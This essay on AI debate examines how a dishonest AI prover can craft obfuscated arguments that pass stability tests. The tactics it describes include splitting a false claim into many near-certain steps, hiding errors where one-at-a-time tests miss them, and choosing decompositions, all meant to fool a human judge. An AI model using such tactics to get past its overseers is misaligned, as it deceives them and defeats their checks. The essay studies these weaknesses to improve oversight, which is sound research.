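# Testing the Stability of an Argument When a Dishonest Debater Chose Its Structure

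## Why a robustness test can fail when the arguer designs the argument

A robustness test, or stability test, of an argument checks whether the conclusion would still hold if there were small errors in the statements that support it. Engineers and policy analysts have long run such tests on mathematical models, calling them sensitivity analysis. AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to check directly. In AI debate, the tester examines an argument that an AI system wrote, and training may reward that system when the argument passes. The same system also decides how to divide the argument into the pieces that the tester varies.

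### How a debate runs

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI agents against each other. The agents take turns making short statements about a question, up to a limit, and a person then decides which agent was more truthful and useful. The researchers hoped that competition would narrow the dispute to something small enough for that person to settle.

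*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with code review. One model writes a large change to a program, and a second model claims that a function in it returns a wrong value on a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step. The second objects to one step, a call to a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second answers that the production machine runs a different version. A human can look up the version without having read the program.

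Theoretical work gives the two sides different jobs. The *prover* answers the question and supports the answer with smaller statements, called *subclaims*. The set of subclaims that the prover chooses for a claim is a *decomposition*, and decomposing the subclaims in turn produces a tree. An *aggregation rule*, such as "all must hold" or "a majority must hold", turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim. The *opponent* checks the prover. The papers call the two Alice and Bob, and call Bob the estimator when his task is to state probabilities. The *judge* is the human whose direct answers settle the smallest subclaims. In the mathematics, the judge appears as an oracle, which anyone can ask yes-or-no questions, but nobody can see how it reaches its answers.

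The debate follows a single path down the tree, so it requires only one final judgement. If every claim splits into ten subclaims and the tree is six levels deep, a full check requires a million judgements at the bottom.

Such a shortcut is useful only if it guarantees both completeness and soundness. *Completeness* means that an honest prover with a true claim can win. *Soundness* means that a false claim loses, or earns less, against an honest opponent. Either is easy to achieve alone (a judge who rejects everything is perfectly sound), and a strict stability test tends to improve soundness but weaken completeness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues openly accept this tradeoff, since their rules reject a true claim if the only arguments a prover can feasibly give for it are unstable.

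### Obfuscated arguments

In a simple recursive debate, the opponent must point to a false subclaim to defeat a false claim. But the opponent can be certain that one exists and still have no practical way to find it. An *obfuscated argument* is one known to contain an error that neither debater can feasibly locate. The standard example comes from prime numbers.

Suppose *N* is the product of two large, undisclosed primes, and a dishonest prover claims that *N* is prime. Fast procedures such as the Miller-Rabin test can reveal that a number is composite without producing a factor, so both debaters know that the claim is false. But no one has published a fast method for finding the factors on ordinary computers, and the security of the RSA cryptosystem depends on that.

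The prover divides the numbers between 1 and *N* into *k* intervals and claims that each contains no factor of *N*. The aggregation rule, "all must hold", is valid because a number with no factor in any interval is prime. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that at most two of the *k* subclaims are false, since *N* has just two prime factors. The opponent has to contest one interval and can only guess which one contains a factor. The prover then divides the contested interval into *k* smaller ones and makes the same claim about each.

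If each round splits a claim into ten intervals, six rounds produce a tree with a million subclaims at the bottom, at most two of them false. An opponent who guesses at every round will end on a true subclaim at least 999,998 times in a million. The judge then checks that subclaim and finds it correct, so the prover wins with a claim that both debaters knew was false. Checking every interval would expose the lie, but it would require all the work that following a single path was supposed to avoid.

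Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who named the problem while working on debate at OpenAI, noticed that the honest and dishonest debaters can raise the same objection to each other's arguments. In the version *Debate update* describes, the honest debater shows that a primality test classifies the number as composite and supplies a proof that the test is reliable. The honest debater can only object to the dishonest debater's intervals by saying that some step must be wrong, though it is impossible to tell which. The dishonest debater can say the same about the proof. A judge who spot-checks either argument will almost always find the checked step correct.

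They did not expect this example to defeat debate in practice. An honest debater could explain to the judge that finding an error in a short proof is far easier than factoring a huge number, so a failed search for errors is evidence that the proof is correct but very weak evidence about the intervals. They were worried about arguments in which an honest debater would have no such difference to point out.

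### The human debates of 2019 and 2020

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues came to this worry by watching people debate. *Writeup* describes their experiments from late 2019, in which two people who understood a physics question argued before a judge who did not. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics* and needed little calculation. In a typical question, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the debaters dispute whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with capable, motivated judges who spent about an hour.

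Dishonest debaters dodged questions, or used a phrase such as "the displacement of the iceberg" in one sense when defending one step and in another sense when defending the next. The team responded with stricter formats, including one that let a debater question an earlier copy of the other side (in human trials, a stand-in for a copy) that had not seen the rest of the debate. Another tactic bears more directly on stability tests. Dishonest debaters often broke the problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. A tester who examined those subclaims one by one would have found no errors in them.

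By 2020 the team had patched the mechanism against many of these tactics, but obfuscated arguments remained a problem. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build one for every physics question they were studying, and it was unclear at the early branches of the resulting trees which half held the mistake. Honest arguments did not look very different. Two honest trees had around 30 nodes each with less than half of the tree written out. The debaters' largest disagreement at the bottom of those trees was roughly 100% against 96%, and a judge often needed to be at least 99% confident before siding with the honest debater, which is probably too much to ask of a person.

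To build such an argument, the prover picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must sound like something an honest debater would offer and be substantial enough that anyone who wrongly assumes it can use it to support the answer. The prover asserts the subclaim, asserts that it implies the answer, and then defends both assertions in the same way.

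A prover can hide an error by dividing the argument for a false claim into many assertions that are each probably true. Suppose *F* is false and *A* is a statement with even odds of being true. The prover argues for *F* by asserting "*A*" and "*A* implies *F*". If *A* is true, the implication is false; if *A* is false, the first assertion is false. Exactly one of the two is therefore false, but someone who cannot settle *A* does not know which. Another round of the same construction yields four assertions, one of them false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions and still only one is false, so each is about 99.9% likely to be true. The prover does not know where the error is either, so cross-examining the prover does not help the opponent find it.

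This evidence is suggestive but fairly thin. The questions came from one narrow field, the debaters were the researchers and their contractors, and, according to the discussion under *Debate update*, nobody had systematically shown the arguments to other experts to see whether they could find the flaws. Later human experiments were more favorable to debate. *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that judges who had not read a story answered questions about it significantly more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. That result concerns whether debate helps a judge at all, and does not settle whether an honest debater can find one false step among a thousand.

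### What sensitivity analysis takes for granted

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters cannot be relied on to find flaws, we can trust an argument only when a random search would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. This requires the argument to be either short or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws. Their conclusion leads directly to the idea of stability.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a literature review. Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of the published papers on it are correct and support it, and the prover says two thirds do. If the claim is false, the true share is at most a half, so the prover has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. That is at least a quarter of the papers listed as supporting, since 1/6 divided by 2/3 is 1/4. An opponent who checks one listed paper at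 random therefore has at least a one in four chance of finding a misreported one. Now suppose the prover says 50 papers out of 99 support the claim. One misreported paper is enough to reverse the majority, and the opponent may have to check all 50 to find it. In the paper's protocol, the prover loses outright if the decomposition is too sensitive by an agreed measure, fractional block sensitivity.

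Much depends on the stability test, and modelers already have methods for measuring stability. *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. An analyst assigns each uncertain input a range and a distribution, runs the model on many samples, and observes how far the output spreads. Sensitivity analysis then identifies the inputs most responsible for the spread, so the analyst can see where better data would help. The analyst has to decide which inputs count as uncertain, how wide their ranges are, and which method to use to find the influential ones. These choices add to the ones already made in building the model.

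The procedure works best when whoever built the model had no stake in the result. Any modeller can make mistakes, but only one with a stake has a reason to put them where the analyst will not look. If the model's structure determines which errors a test can detect, and the modeller chose that structure with the test in mind, the model may pass because it is sound or because its errors are well hidden.

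Lo Piano and colleagues (2023) describe modellers who understate the uncertainty of their inputs to make a prediction look precise, and others who exaggerate it to defeat a regulator's assessment. When the parties to a dispute disagree about what to model and how, Lo Piano and colleagues argue, a technical sensitivity analysis is not enough. Their remedy is sensitivity auditing, which Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012) set out in *What do I make of your Latinorum?* as an extension of quality control for science used in policy. The 2023 version is a checklist of seven rules, two of which are to look for hidden assumptions and to watch for mathematics used as rhetoric.

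A checklist of this sort suits a public dispute over one model that many people can study at length. But a prover writes a new small model for every claim it decomposes, and a training run may contain many debates. If a flawed test lets some kind of bad argument through, training rewards the prover for producing more of that kind, even if nobody intends to deceive. Human readers cannot audit arguments as fast as training produces them, and an audit does not provide the bound that debate theorists want on how often a false claim can get past an opponent with limited resources.

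### What a dishonest prover may choose

The reliability of a stability test depends on which parts of the argument the prover controls. The literature review is enough to distinguish the three possibilities.

The prover may choose the subclaims, so it can decide which papers go on the list and whether twenty papers that reuse one dataset count as twenty pieces of evidence or one.

The prover may choose the aggregation rule. If 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one error is enough to overturn the conclusion under the rule "a majority must hold". Under the rule "at least ten papers must hold", the conclusion looks very secure, because 41 of the 50 would have to fail. The two rules use the same evidence but differ in whether meeting them is a good reason to believe the claim, and varying the answers cannot reveal that difference.

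The prover may also choose the stated answers or probabilities that the tester starts from and varies. A prover who reports a margin of one paper fails the stability test, so a dishonest prover will report a two-thirds majority instead. That passes the test but requires lying about more papers, so in this case at least, the test makes a random check more likely to find a lie.

Debate designs differ in how much of this they leave open.

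| Debate | Who picks the subclaims | Who sets the aggregation rule | Who states answers or probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debates of Barnes and Christiano | Each debater, for their own argument | Left implicit in the argument; the other side may contest it | Both debaters |
| Prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Prover | Fixed in advance | Opponent, as probabilities |
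| Protocol of Li and colleagues | Prover | All parties agree on it at the start | Prover, as yes-or-no answers |

Agreement on the rule is a little weaker than it looks. In Li and colleagues' definition, the rule takes the claim and the proposed subclaims as inputs along with the answers, so different subclaims can change the function applied to the answers. They require that a human can easily verify that the rule gives the right answer whenever the subclaim answers are right, and they let the rule reject decompositions for which this is hard to see.

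In every row, a debater chooses the subclaims, and it is hard to see who else could. The judge cannot split the claim, because debate is meant for questions that the judge does not understand well enough to split. Even if a designer stops the prover from choosing the rule and the probabilities, the prover still decides which subclaims there are to perturb. It is therefore unclear whether any measure based on perturbing those subclaims can be trusted.

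## Measuring the sensitivity of an argument as given

Some limits of sensitivity analysis would remain even if every author were honest, so it is worth working through the honest case first.

### Writing the argument as a network

Much of this work concerns *Bayesian networks*, also called belief networks. Chan and Darwiche (2011), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, describe a network as having two parts. One is a diagram in which each node stands for a variable, such as whether there is a fire, and each arrow for a direct influence of one variable on another. The other is a set of tables. A variable's table gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of its *parents*, the variables with arrows into it. The entries in these tables are the network's *parameters*. (Most of the results on these networks date from 1996 to 2008, and several of the papers carry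 the later year in which an online archive posted them.)

Suppose a prover claims that a change to a program introduced a bug, and offers a failed automated test as evidence. A tester can measure the sensitivity of this argument in five steps.

1. Write each claim as a variable that is true or false: "the change introduced a bug" and "the test failed".
2. Draw an arrow from the bug to the test result and fill in the tables. Say that 30% of changes like this one introduce a bug (the prior), and that the test fails on 90% of the changes with a bug (the true-positive rate) and on 5% of the changes without one (the false-positive rate).
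3. Choose the *query*, which is the probability whose stability matters. Here it is the probability of a bug given that the test failed.
4. Move one parameter to another plausible value and leave the rest alone.
5. Recompute the query and record how far it moved.

Out of 1,000 such changes, 300 have a bug, and the test fails on 270 of them. The other 700 are sound, and the test fails on 35 of those. The probability of a bug given a failure is therefore 270/305, or 0.885. If the false-positive rate is 0.10 instead of 0.05, the test fails on 70 sound changes and the probability drops to 270/340, or 0.794. An error of five percentage points in the false-positive rate therefore changes the probability of a bug by about nine percentage points.

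### The sensitivity function

This is a one-at-a-time test, which the literature calls one-way analysis. The tester does not have to repeat it for every possible value of the parameter, because the query always depends on a single parameter *x* in the same simple way:

f(x) = (ax + b) / (cx + d)

The constants *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* come from the rest of the network. *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* (Kjærulff and van der Gaag, 2013) gives a short proof of the formula. The query is the probability of the claim and the evidence together, divided by the probability of the evidence. Both probabilities are sums of products of table entries, and no product contains *x* more than once, so both are linear in *x*. In the bug example, the query equals 0.27 / (0.7x + 0.27), where *x* is the false-positive rate.

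The probabilities in a row of a table must add up to one, so when one changes, the others must change too. In a row with two values, the first determines the second, but in a longer row the analyst must choose how to adjust the others. Analysts usually keep the ratios among them fixed. For example, if three entries are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the first rises to 0.8, the other two fall to 0.15 and 0.05.

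Many analysts report only the slope of this function at the parameter's stated value, which *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) describes as the standard summary. In the example, the slope at 0.05 is about −2.03, so a small error in the false-positive rate moves the conclusion about twice as far in the other direction. The slope poorly predicts the effect of larger errors. At a false-positive rate of 0.30, a straight line with that slope would give a 0.38 probability of a bug, while the function gives 0.56.

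A judge may care less about the slope than about how far a parameter can move before the verdict changes. Renooij and van der Gaag (2012), in *Evidence-invariant Sensitivity Bounds*, use the term *admissible deviation* for the range in which a parameter can move without changing which answer is most likely. In the example, a bug remains the more likely answer until the false-positive rate reaches 0.386, but a judge who wants to be at least 80% sure would have to change the verdict at 0.096. Whether the argument passes therefore depends on the judge's standard of proof as well as on the network, and a tester should set that standard before seeing the result.

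The result also depends on what the debaters have observed. If the test had passed, the query would be different and would have its own function of the same three numbers. Renooij and van der Gaag point out that this makes a complete analysis infeasible for many real networks. With 25 observable variables of three values each, there are about 850 billion full sets of observations, and each would need its own analysis.

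### How far one parameter can move the conclusion

Chan and Darwiche found a limit that applies to every network. It uses *odds*, which are a probability divided by its complement, so that a probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4. The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. For a parameter of a variable with two values, Chan and Darwiche proved that

|change in log-odds of the query| ≤ |change in log-odds of the parameter|

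In the bug example, moving the false-positive rate from 0.05 to 0.10 changes its log-odds from −2.94 to −2.20, a shift of 0.747. The log-odds of a bug fall from 2.04 to 1.35, a shift of 0.693, which is just inside the limit of 0.747. Without seeing the network, someone could have worked out from the original probability of 0.885 and the 0.747 shift that the new probability must lie between 0.785 and 0.942.

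The proof starts from the fact that the slope of the query's probability *p* with respect to the parameter's value *x* can be no steeper than p(1 − p) / [x(1 − x)]. In the example, this limit is 2.14 and the actual slope is 2.03. We then move the *p* terms to one side and the *x* terms to the other, and add up the small steps between the old and new values, which gives a difference of log-odds on each side. Renooij and van der Gaag later showed that the same limit holds for variables with more than two values, provided the other entries in the row keep their ratios.

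Here is what happens when each of the three numbers in the example moves five percentage points in the direction that hurts the prover:

| Parameter | Change | Probability of a bug | Log-odds shift of the parameter | Log-odds shift of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.794 | 0.747 | 0.693 |
| Prior | 0.30 to 0.25 | 0.857 | 0.251 | 0.251 |
| True-positive rate | 0.90 to 0.85 | 0.879 | 0.463 | 0.057 |

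The false-positive rate matters most, so a tester with limited time should check it first. The two shifts are equal for the prior. Chan and Darwiche showed that this always happens when the parameter is the prior probability of the queried claim, because the evidence multiplies the claim's odds by a factor that does not depend on the prior.

The limit explains why some tiny errors have large effects. One of Chan and Darwiche's networks models a fire alarm that someone may have tampered with. When people are reported to be leaving the building and there is no sign of smoke, the network puts the probability of tampering at 0.50. Their software, SamIam, looks for the smallest change to each parameter that would raise this to 0.65. Raising the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 is enough, and so is lowering the probability of a false report from 0.01 to 0.0047. Both changes are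 smaller than two percentage points but large in terms of odds. Chan and Darwiche also constructed a network in which changing a parameter to exactly zero lowers the probability of the conclusion from 0.5 to 0, however close to zero the parameter already was.

When an argument's subclaims are nearly certain, small changes in their probabilities can matter a lot. Lowering a probability from 0.999 to 0.99 is a change of only 0.9 percentage points, but it makes error ten times as likely and lowers the log-odds by 2.3. A tester who moves every subclaim by the same number of percentage points will therefore test some subclaims much more severely than others. Moving them by equal amounts of log-odds avoids this.

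A test that shifts an argument's numbers one at a time, each by the same small amount in log-odds, will find the argument stable whatever its structure and whoever designed it. Suppose each number may be off by 0.1 in log-odds, about the difference between 0.50 and 0.525, and the conclusion has a probability of 0.9. In any network, moving one number can lower that probability to 0.891 at worst, so the tester could have known the result before looking at the argument.

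Lowering the conclusion from 0.9 to 0.5 takes a log-odds shift of 2.2, so at least 22 of the parameters have to move together. An argument can be very fragile under small log-odds changes only if many parameters move at once. A prover can arrange this, for example by resting the claim on a long conjunction of subclaims.

Measuring changes in percentage points does not always fix the one-at-a-time test either. Renooij and van der Gaag note that when nobody has observed anything that depends on a variable, directly or through other variables, the query is a linear function of that variable's parameters, with a slope of at most 1. Many decompositions have this form because they consist of uncertain subclaims and a rule that combines them, with no observations further down. In such an argument, an error of one percentage point in a single subclaim never moves the conclusion by more than one percentage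 point.

### Moving several parameters at once

If all three numbers in the bug example are off by five points in the harmful direction, the probability of a bug falls to 0.739, lower than any one of these changes alone could take it. To extend the limit on single changes to this case, a tester can treat the parameters as moving one after another, apply the limit at each step, and add up the results. The three parameter shifts in the table sum to 1.46, and the conclusion shifts by 1.00.

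The sum is a safe limit, but it can be very loose because it assumes that every parameter has the largest influence possible. Finding the true effect requires the joint sensitivity function. For two parameters, this function is still a ratio, but its numerator and denominator each contain a term with the product of the two parameters. Kwisthout and van der Gaag (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of Sensitivity Analysis and Parameter Tuning*, explain that these terms capture the interaction between the parameters. Testing one parameter at a time gives no information about these terms.

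Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, give an example of what tests that vary one parameter at a time miss. In their fire network, the probability that someone tampered with the alarm is 2.87%, given that smoke is visible and people are leaving. They ask which changes would lower this probability to 1%. The only single parameter that can do so is the prior probability of tampering. Changing several entries in the alarm's probability table together also works, but a tester who changed them one at a time might conclude that the table is irrelevant.

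Changing several probabilities together can also achieve the same effect with smaller errors. In another of their examples, a blood test is positive, a urine test is negative, and the probability of pregnancy is 90%. If only the blood test's false-positive rate can change, it has to fall from 10% to 5% to raise that probability to 95%. If the false-negative rate can change too, the false-positive rate only has to fall to 5.8%, provided the false-negative rate falls from 30% to 19.1%.

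Chan and Darwiche measure a change to a whole table by the largest log-odds shift in any of its rows, and treat that as a limit on how far any query can move. The limit is too low in the blood-test example, where the two rates each shift by about 0.6 but the log-odds of pregnancy shift by about 0.7. A tester who needs a guaranteed limit should add the shifts.

The computation needed for joint analysis grows quickly with the number of parameters. Kjærulff and van der Gaag's method needs only three passes through a network to find the sensitivity functions for all its parameters, varied one at a time. When *n* parameters are varied together, the numerator and denominator of the ratio can each have 2ⁿ coefficients, so 20 parameters may require about a million in each. There are also many combinations to choose from. In a 38-variable network that models a heart defect, Kjærulff and van der Gaag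 found that an average of 738 parameters were relevant to a patient's case, which gives about 272,000 pairs and 67 million triples.

Chan and Darwiche showed that finding changes to several parameters within one table takes hardly more computation than finding changes to a single parameter, because entries in different rows of the same table never multiply each other. Each additional table multiplies the computation by roughly that table's size, so they recommend examining only a small set of tables, chosen by the slopes of the single-parameter functions. This is sensible when the network's author is honest, but it works less well against a prover who has kept every slope small.

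Better algorithms are unlikely to remove the difficulty. Kwisthout and van der Gaag studied how hard it is to find values for a set of parameters that push a query past a given threshold, including a version that caps the total change. They proved that in general these problems are complete for the class NP^PP. Roughly, even someone who guessed the worst combination correctly would need a hard probability calculation to confirm it. The problem remains hard in networks where at most one path connects any two variables, and when the parameters come from only a few tables. These are worst-case results, so particular arguments may still be easy to analyze. They advise researchers to focus on a limited number of parameters in networks where computing probabilities is tractable.

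*The diameter of a stochastic matrix* (2024) notes that most analysts usually vary one table entry at a time, rather than several jointly, because joint analysis takes more computation. Newer methods, it adds, have made more complex analyses possible.

### Experiments suggesting that the numbers hardly matter

None of this would be much of a problem if networks were robust to errors in their numbers. In *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*, Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996) reported evidence that they often are. In a companion paper that also first appeared in 1996, *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013) describe the noise experiments and try to explain the result.

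The team took three networks for diagnosing liver and bile disease, with 42, 146 and 245 nodes, from a larger medical knowledge base. They generated artificial patients from the full knowledge base, so they knew which diseases each patient had. They then added independent random noise to the log-odds of each probability in the networks. Even at the lowest of the three noise levels, an error of one standard deviation multiplied or divided the odds by ten, which turns a probability of 0.5 into 0.91 or 0.09. At the highest level, the factor was a thousand. They ran 273 versions of the networks and scored each by the average probability it gave to the correct diagnosis across the cases.

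Performance fell surprisingly little as the noise increased. One of the two explanations Henrion and colleagues offer is that many of the correct probabilities were already close to zero or one, where noise in the log-odds barely changes the probability. Chan and Darwiche's slope limit supports this, since p(1 − p) is tiny near zero and one. This is less reassuring in a debate where the judge has to be at least 99% sure, as judges in the human debates often did. A log-odds shift of 0.7 lowers a probability of 0.99 only to 0.98, but that doubles the chance that the conclusion is wrong and leaves the probability below the judge's standard.

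Henrion and colleagues give another reason why random noise in probabilities matters less than people expect, which is that it can leave the score unchanged. Suppose a disease is present in 70% of patients with certain symptoms. One program always reports a probability of 0.7. Another picks half of these patients at random and reports 1 for them and 0.4 for the rest. Both give the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.58, so they get the same score.

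Kjærulff and van der Gaag saw the averaging as a reason to doubt the result, because it conceals variation in the probability of the true diagnosis, which is where they argued errors in the parameters show up. They concluded that the experiments could not settle whether Bayesian networks are sensitive, and pointed to a 1999 study by Coupé and colleagues that found high sensitivities using real patient data. In *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, Kipersztok and Wang (2001) argued that differences in sensitivity measured with this kind of noise may be valid only while the noisy probabilities still cluster around a single value. But Henrion and colleagues wrote that most of the noisy probabilities lay near zero or one at every noise level in the 1996 experiments.

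Kjærulff and van der Gaag's objection is especially strong for debate because a judge rules on one argument at a time, and a good average over other arguments does not make that one correct. A hospital that diagnoses thousands of patients may have some use for an average.

The noise was also independent, so errors in one direction tended to cancel errors in the other. Suppose 100 parameters can each shift the log-odds of a conclusion by 0.1, and the shifts add. If their directions are random, the total shift will typically be around 1, which could lower the conclusion's probability from 0.9 to about 0.77. If they all lower the log-odds, the total is 10 and the probability falls to nearly 0. Sampling random errors would almost never produce shifts that all point the same way, but a prover who wants a false conclusion has an incentive to make errors that do.

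Henrion and colleagues warned that networks used for prediction may be more sensitive than those used for diagnosis, and that most of the influences in their networks were of one mathematical type. They also suggested studying noise that imitates the systematic biases of human judgement. Their experiments are decent evidence that honest, independent imprecision often does little harm on average in diagnostic networks of this type, but they provide little evidence about errors that someone has chosen.

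### What the analysis holds fixed

Every calculation so far has kept the diagram fixed. Chan and Darwiche ask which parameters to change, "assuming that the network structure is correct". Their limit on log-odds holds for any structure, but it compares two networks with the same structure, so it does not limit how far the conclusion would move if the structure were wrong.

An argument's structure includes the prover's choice of subclaims and which of them bear on which others. If the prover has counted one dataset as several pieces of evidence, as could happen in the literature review, the tester can vary every entry in the tables without discovering it. *The diameter of a stochastic matrix* mentions techniques that examine the structure a little, by measuring how much an existing arrow matters, for example by removing it. These techniques start from the author's diagram, so a tester cannot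 use them to find a subclaim that the author left out.

Pradhan and colleagues tested one kind of omission by giving their networks patients with diseases that the networks did not contain. Performance suffered only modestly, but nobody had chosen the missing diseases to mislead the diagnosis. They concluded more broadly that identifying the right diseases, findings and relationships matters more than attaching precise numbers to them. In a debate, the prover does that more important part of the work.

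The analysis usually holds the aggregation rule fixed as well. The rule "all must hold" gives the claim probability 1 if every subclaim is true and 0 otherwise. Chan and Darwiche's limit does not apply to these probabilities because their log-odds are infinite. If the rule is slightly unreliable, so that the conclusion holds only 99% of the time when every subclaim is true, the change from 1 to 0.99 is infinite in log-odds, and a test that changes probabilities by a finite amount of log-odds cannot include it.

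## How the choice of subclaims can hide a weak point

Statisticians have long criticized one-at-a-time tests for missing weaknesses that appear only when several inputs are wrong together, which can happen even when the modeller is honest. A dishonest prover can create such a weakness on purpose, or put the weak point in a part of the argument that the tester doesn't vary. To address this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that the opponent can still win when the prover produces an unstable decomposition into questions that are hard to answer.

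A prover has at least four ways to hide a weak point. It can split a doubtful claim into many small steps, choose a scale on which large errors look small, bundle a doubtful premise into a broader claim or leave it unstated, or copy one fact into several subclaims. The examples are all constructed, use round numbers, and treat errors in different subclaims as independent unless stated otherwise.

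### The published case against one-at-a-time tests

*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric argument against testing a model's inputs one at a time. If a model has three inputs, each ranging from 0 to 1, the possible combinations fill a cube. The analyst starts at the center, with every input at 0.5. Moving one input to its minimum or maximum takes the analyst to the middle of a face, so the analyst never reaches a corner, where all three inputs are at their extremes.

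All the points the analyst tries lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, and that sphere fills about half the cube. The share shrinks quickly as inputs are added. With ten inputs it is 0.25%, so one-at-a-time testing leaves more than 99.75% of the combinations unexplored (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019, *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*). *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025) calls even 0.25% a very generous upper bound, because the tested points form a thin cross inside the sphere.

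The percentage makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Any practical number of trials leaves most of a ten-dimensional space untested, but this does no harm if the model behaves there much as it does near the center. A linear model does, because the effects of separate changes add up, and Saltelli and colleagues accept one-at-a-time testing for such models. In other models, inputs can have an effect in combination that none of them has alone. UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016) describes a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for a particular combination.

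A tester who varies one subclaim at a time can mistake a nonlinear argument for a linear one. If a claim depends on two independent subclaims both being true, its probability is the product of theirs, so it changes linearly with either one while the other stays fixed. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026) make this point in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* about investment models that multiply a price by a quantity. Doubling either one doubles the revenue, but doubling both quadruples it.

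These critics instead recommend *global sensitivity analysis*, in which the analyst varies all the inputs at once across their ranges. The most common version reports *Sobol indices*. An input's first-order index is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst fixed that input. Its total index also counts the variance that the input causes in combination with others. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* applies the method to the networks that the previous section used to represent arguments. On benchmark networks, the Sobol indices could differ significantly from the one-at-a-time results.

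Surveys suggest that many analysts have not taken this advice. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields, published between 2012 and 2017. They found that 34% used one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, 41% used global methods, and the rest had no sensitivity analysis or did not make the method clear. The share that used an inadequate method depends on how many of the models were linear, which the papers often left unclear. It is a little over 20% if all the unclear models were linear, and as high as 65% on the harshest count.

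UABDivulga reports that a much higher share, about 96% of analyses published in 2014, did not combine changes to the inputs. This figure comes from a keyword search that counted an analysis as global only if the paper named a known technique. Saltelli and colleagues think this method probably undercounts global analyses, so figures based on reading the papers are more reliable.

In a more recent survey, Kozlova and Yeomans read 131 papers on real options, which are models that estimate the value of being able to delay, expand or abandon an investment. Of these papers, 66% included tests that varied one input at a time, 22% included tests that varied two at a time, and only four papers used a global method. Two thirds of the papers examined between two and five inputs, and 6% examined more than ten. All of the papers mentioned sensitivity analysis in their title, abstract or keywords. Most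 papers on real options do not, so the field as a whole may well do worse.

Some of the reasons for varying one input at a time are innocent. Any change in the output must come from that input, which makes the result easy to explain. But Saltelli and colleagues also report a suggestion by the economist Edward Leamer that modellers avoid global methods because an honest analysis may produce a range of outcomes too wide to be useful to whoever commissioned the model. A prover whose reward depends on passing a stability test has a similar reason to prefer a test that produces a narrow range.

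### Splitting

Suppose a prover claims that a rewritten program does exactly what the old one did. It lists 100 functions and says that each behaves as before. The aggregation rule is "all must hold", and each subclaim has a probability of 0.99. The probability of the claim is

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366

The claim is therefore more likely false than true, even though a judge who examines any one function will find that the subclaim about it is almost certainly true.

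A one-at-a-time test makes this argument look very stable. If the tester lowers any one of the 100 subclaims from 0.99 to 0.98, the probability of the claim falls only from 0.366 to 0.362. But if all 100 subclaims are really at 0.98, the probability of the claim is 0.133.

The prover can make the effect of a single error as small as it likes by splitting further. Suppose it writes an argument with the same overall probability of 0.366 as one step, or as 10, 100 or 1,000 equally reliable steps. The tester then doubles the odds that a step is wrong, either for one step or for all of them:

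| Number of steps | Probability of each step | Claim if one step is worse | Claim if every step is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | 0.224 | 0.224 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.334 | 0.147 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.362 | 0.135 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.366 | 0.134 |

With a single step, doubling the odds of error lowers the probability of the claim by 0.142. With 1,000 steps, doubling the odds of error in one step lowers it by less than 0.0004. The damage from an error that affects every step grows slightly as the number of steps increases. The rows differ only in how many steps the prover uses to present the same evidence.

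The tester has enough information to discover this, but must add up the effects instead of looking for the largest. In the argument with 100 steps, each reduction to 0.98 causes a loss of 0.0037, and 100 of these losses sum to 0.37. That overstates the true joint loss of 0.233, but it is a far better warning than the single largest effect of 0.0037.

A global analysis with randomly sampled inputs would not be much better here. If each subclaim's probability varies independently and evenly between 0.98 and 1, the probability of the claim will fall between about 0.33 and 0.41 in 95% of samples. High and low values mostly cancel, so the samples almost never come close to having all 100 subclaims at 0.98. Each subclaim also has a Sobol index of only about 0.01, so the tester has no reason to examine any of them. But since every subclaim supports the claim, the tester knows in advance that the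 claim is least probable when all the subclaims are at 0.98, and can calculate its probability in that case directly.

The figure of 0.366 depends on the errors being independent. If the steps tend to fail together, the probability that the claim is true is higher, up to 0.99. If exactly one of the 100 steps is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, every step still has a 0.99 probability of being true, but the claim is certainly false. Barnes and Christiano's recipe for obfuscated arguments produces this last pattern.

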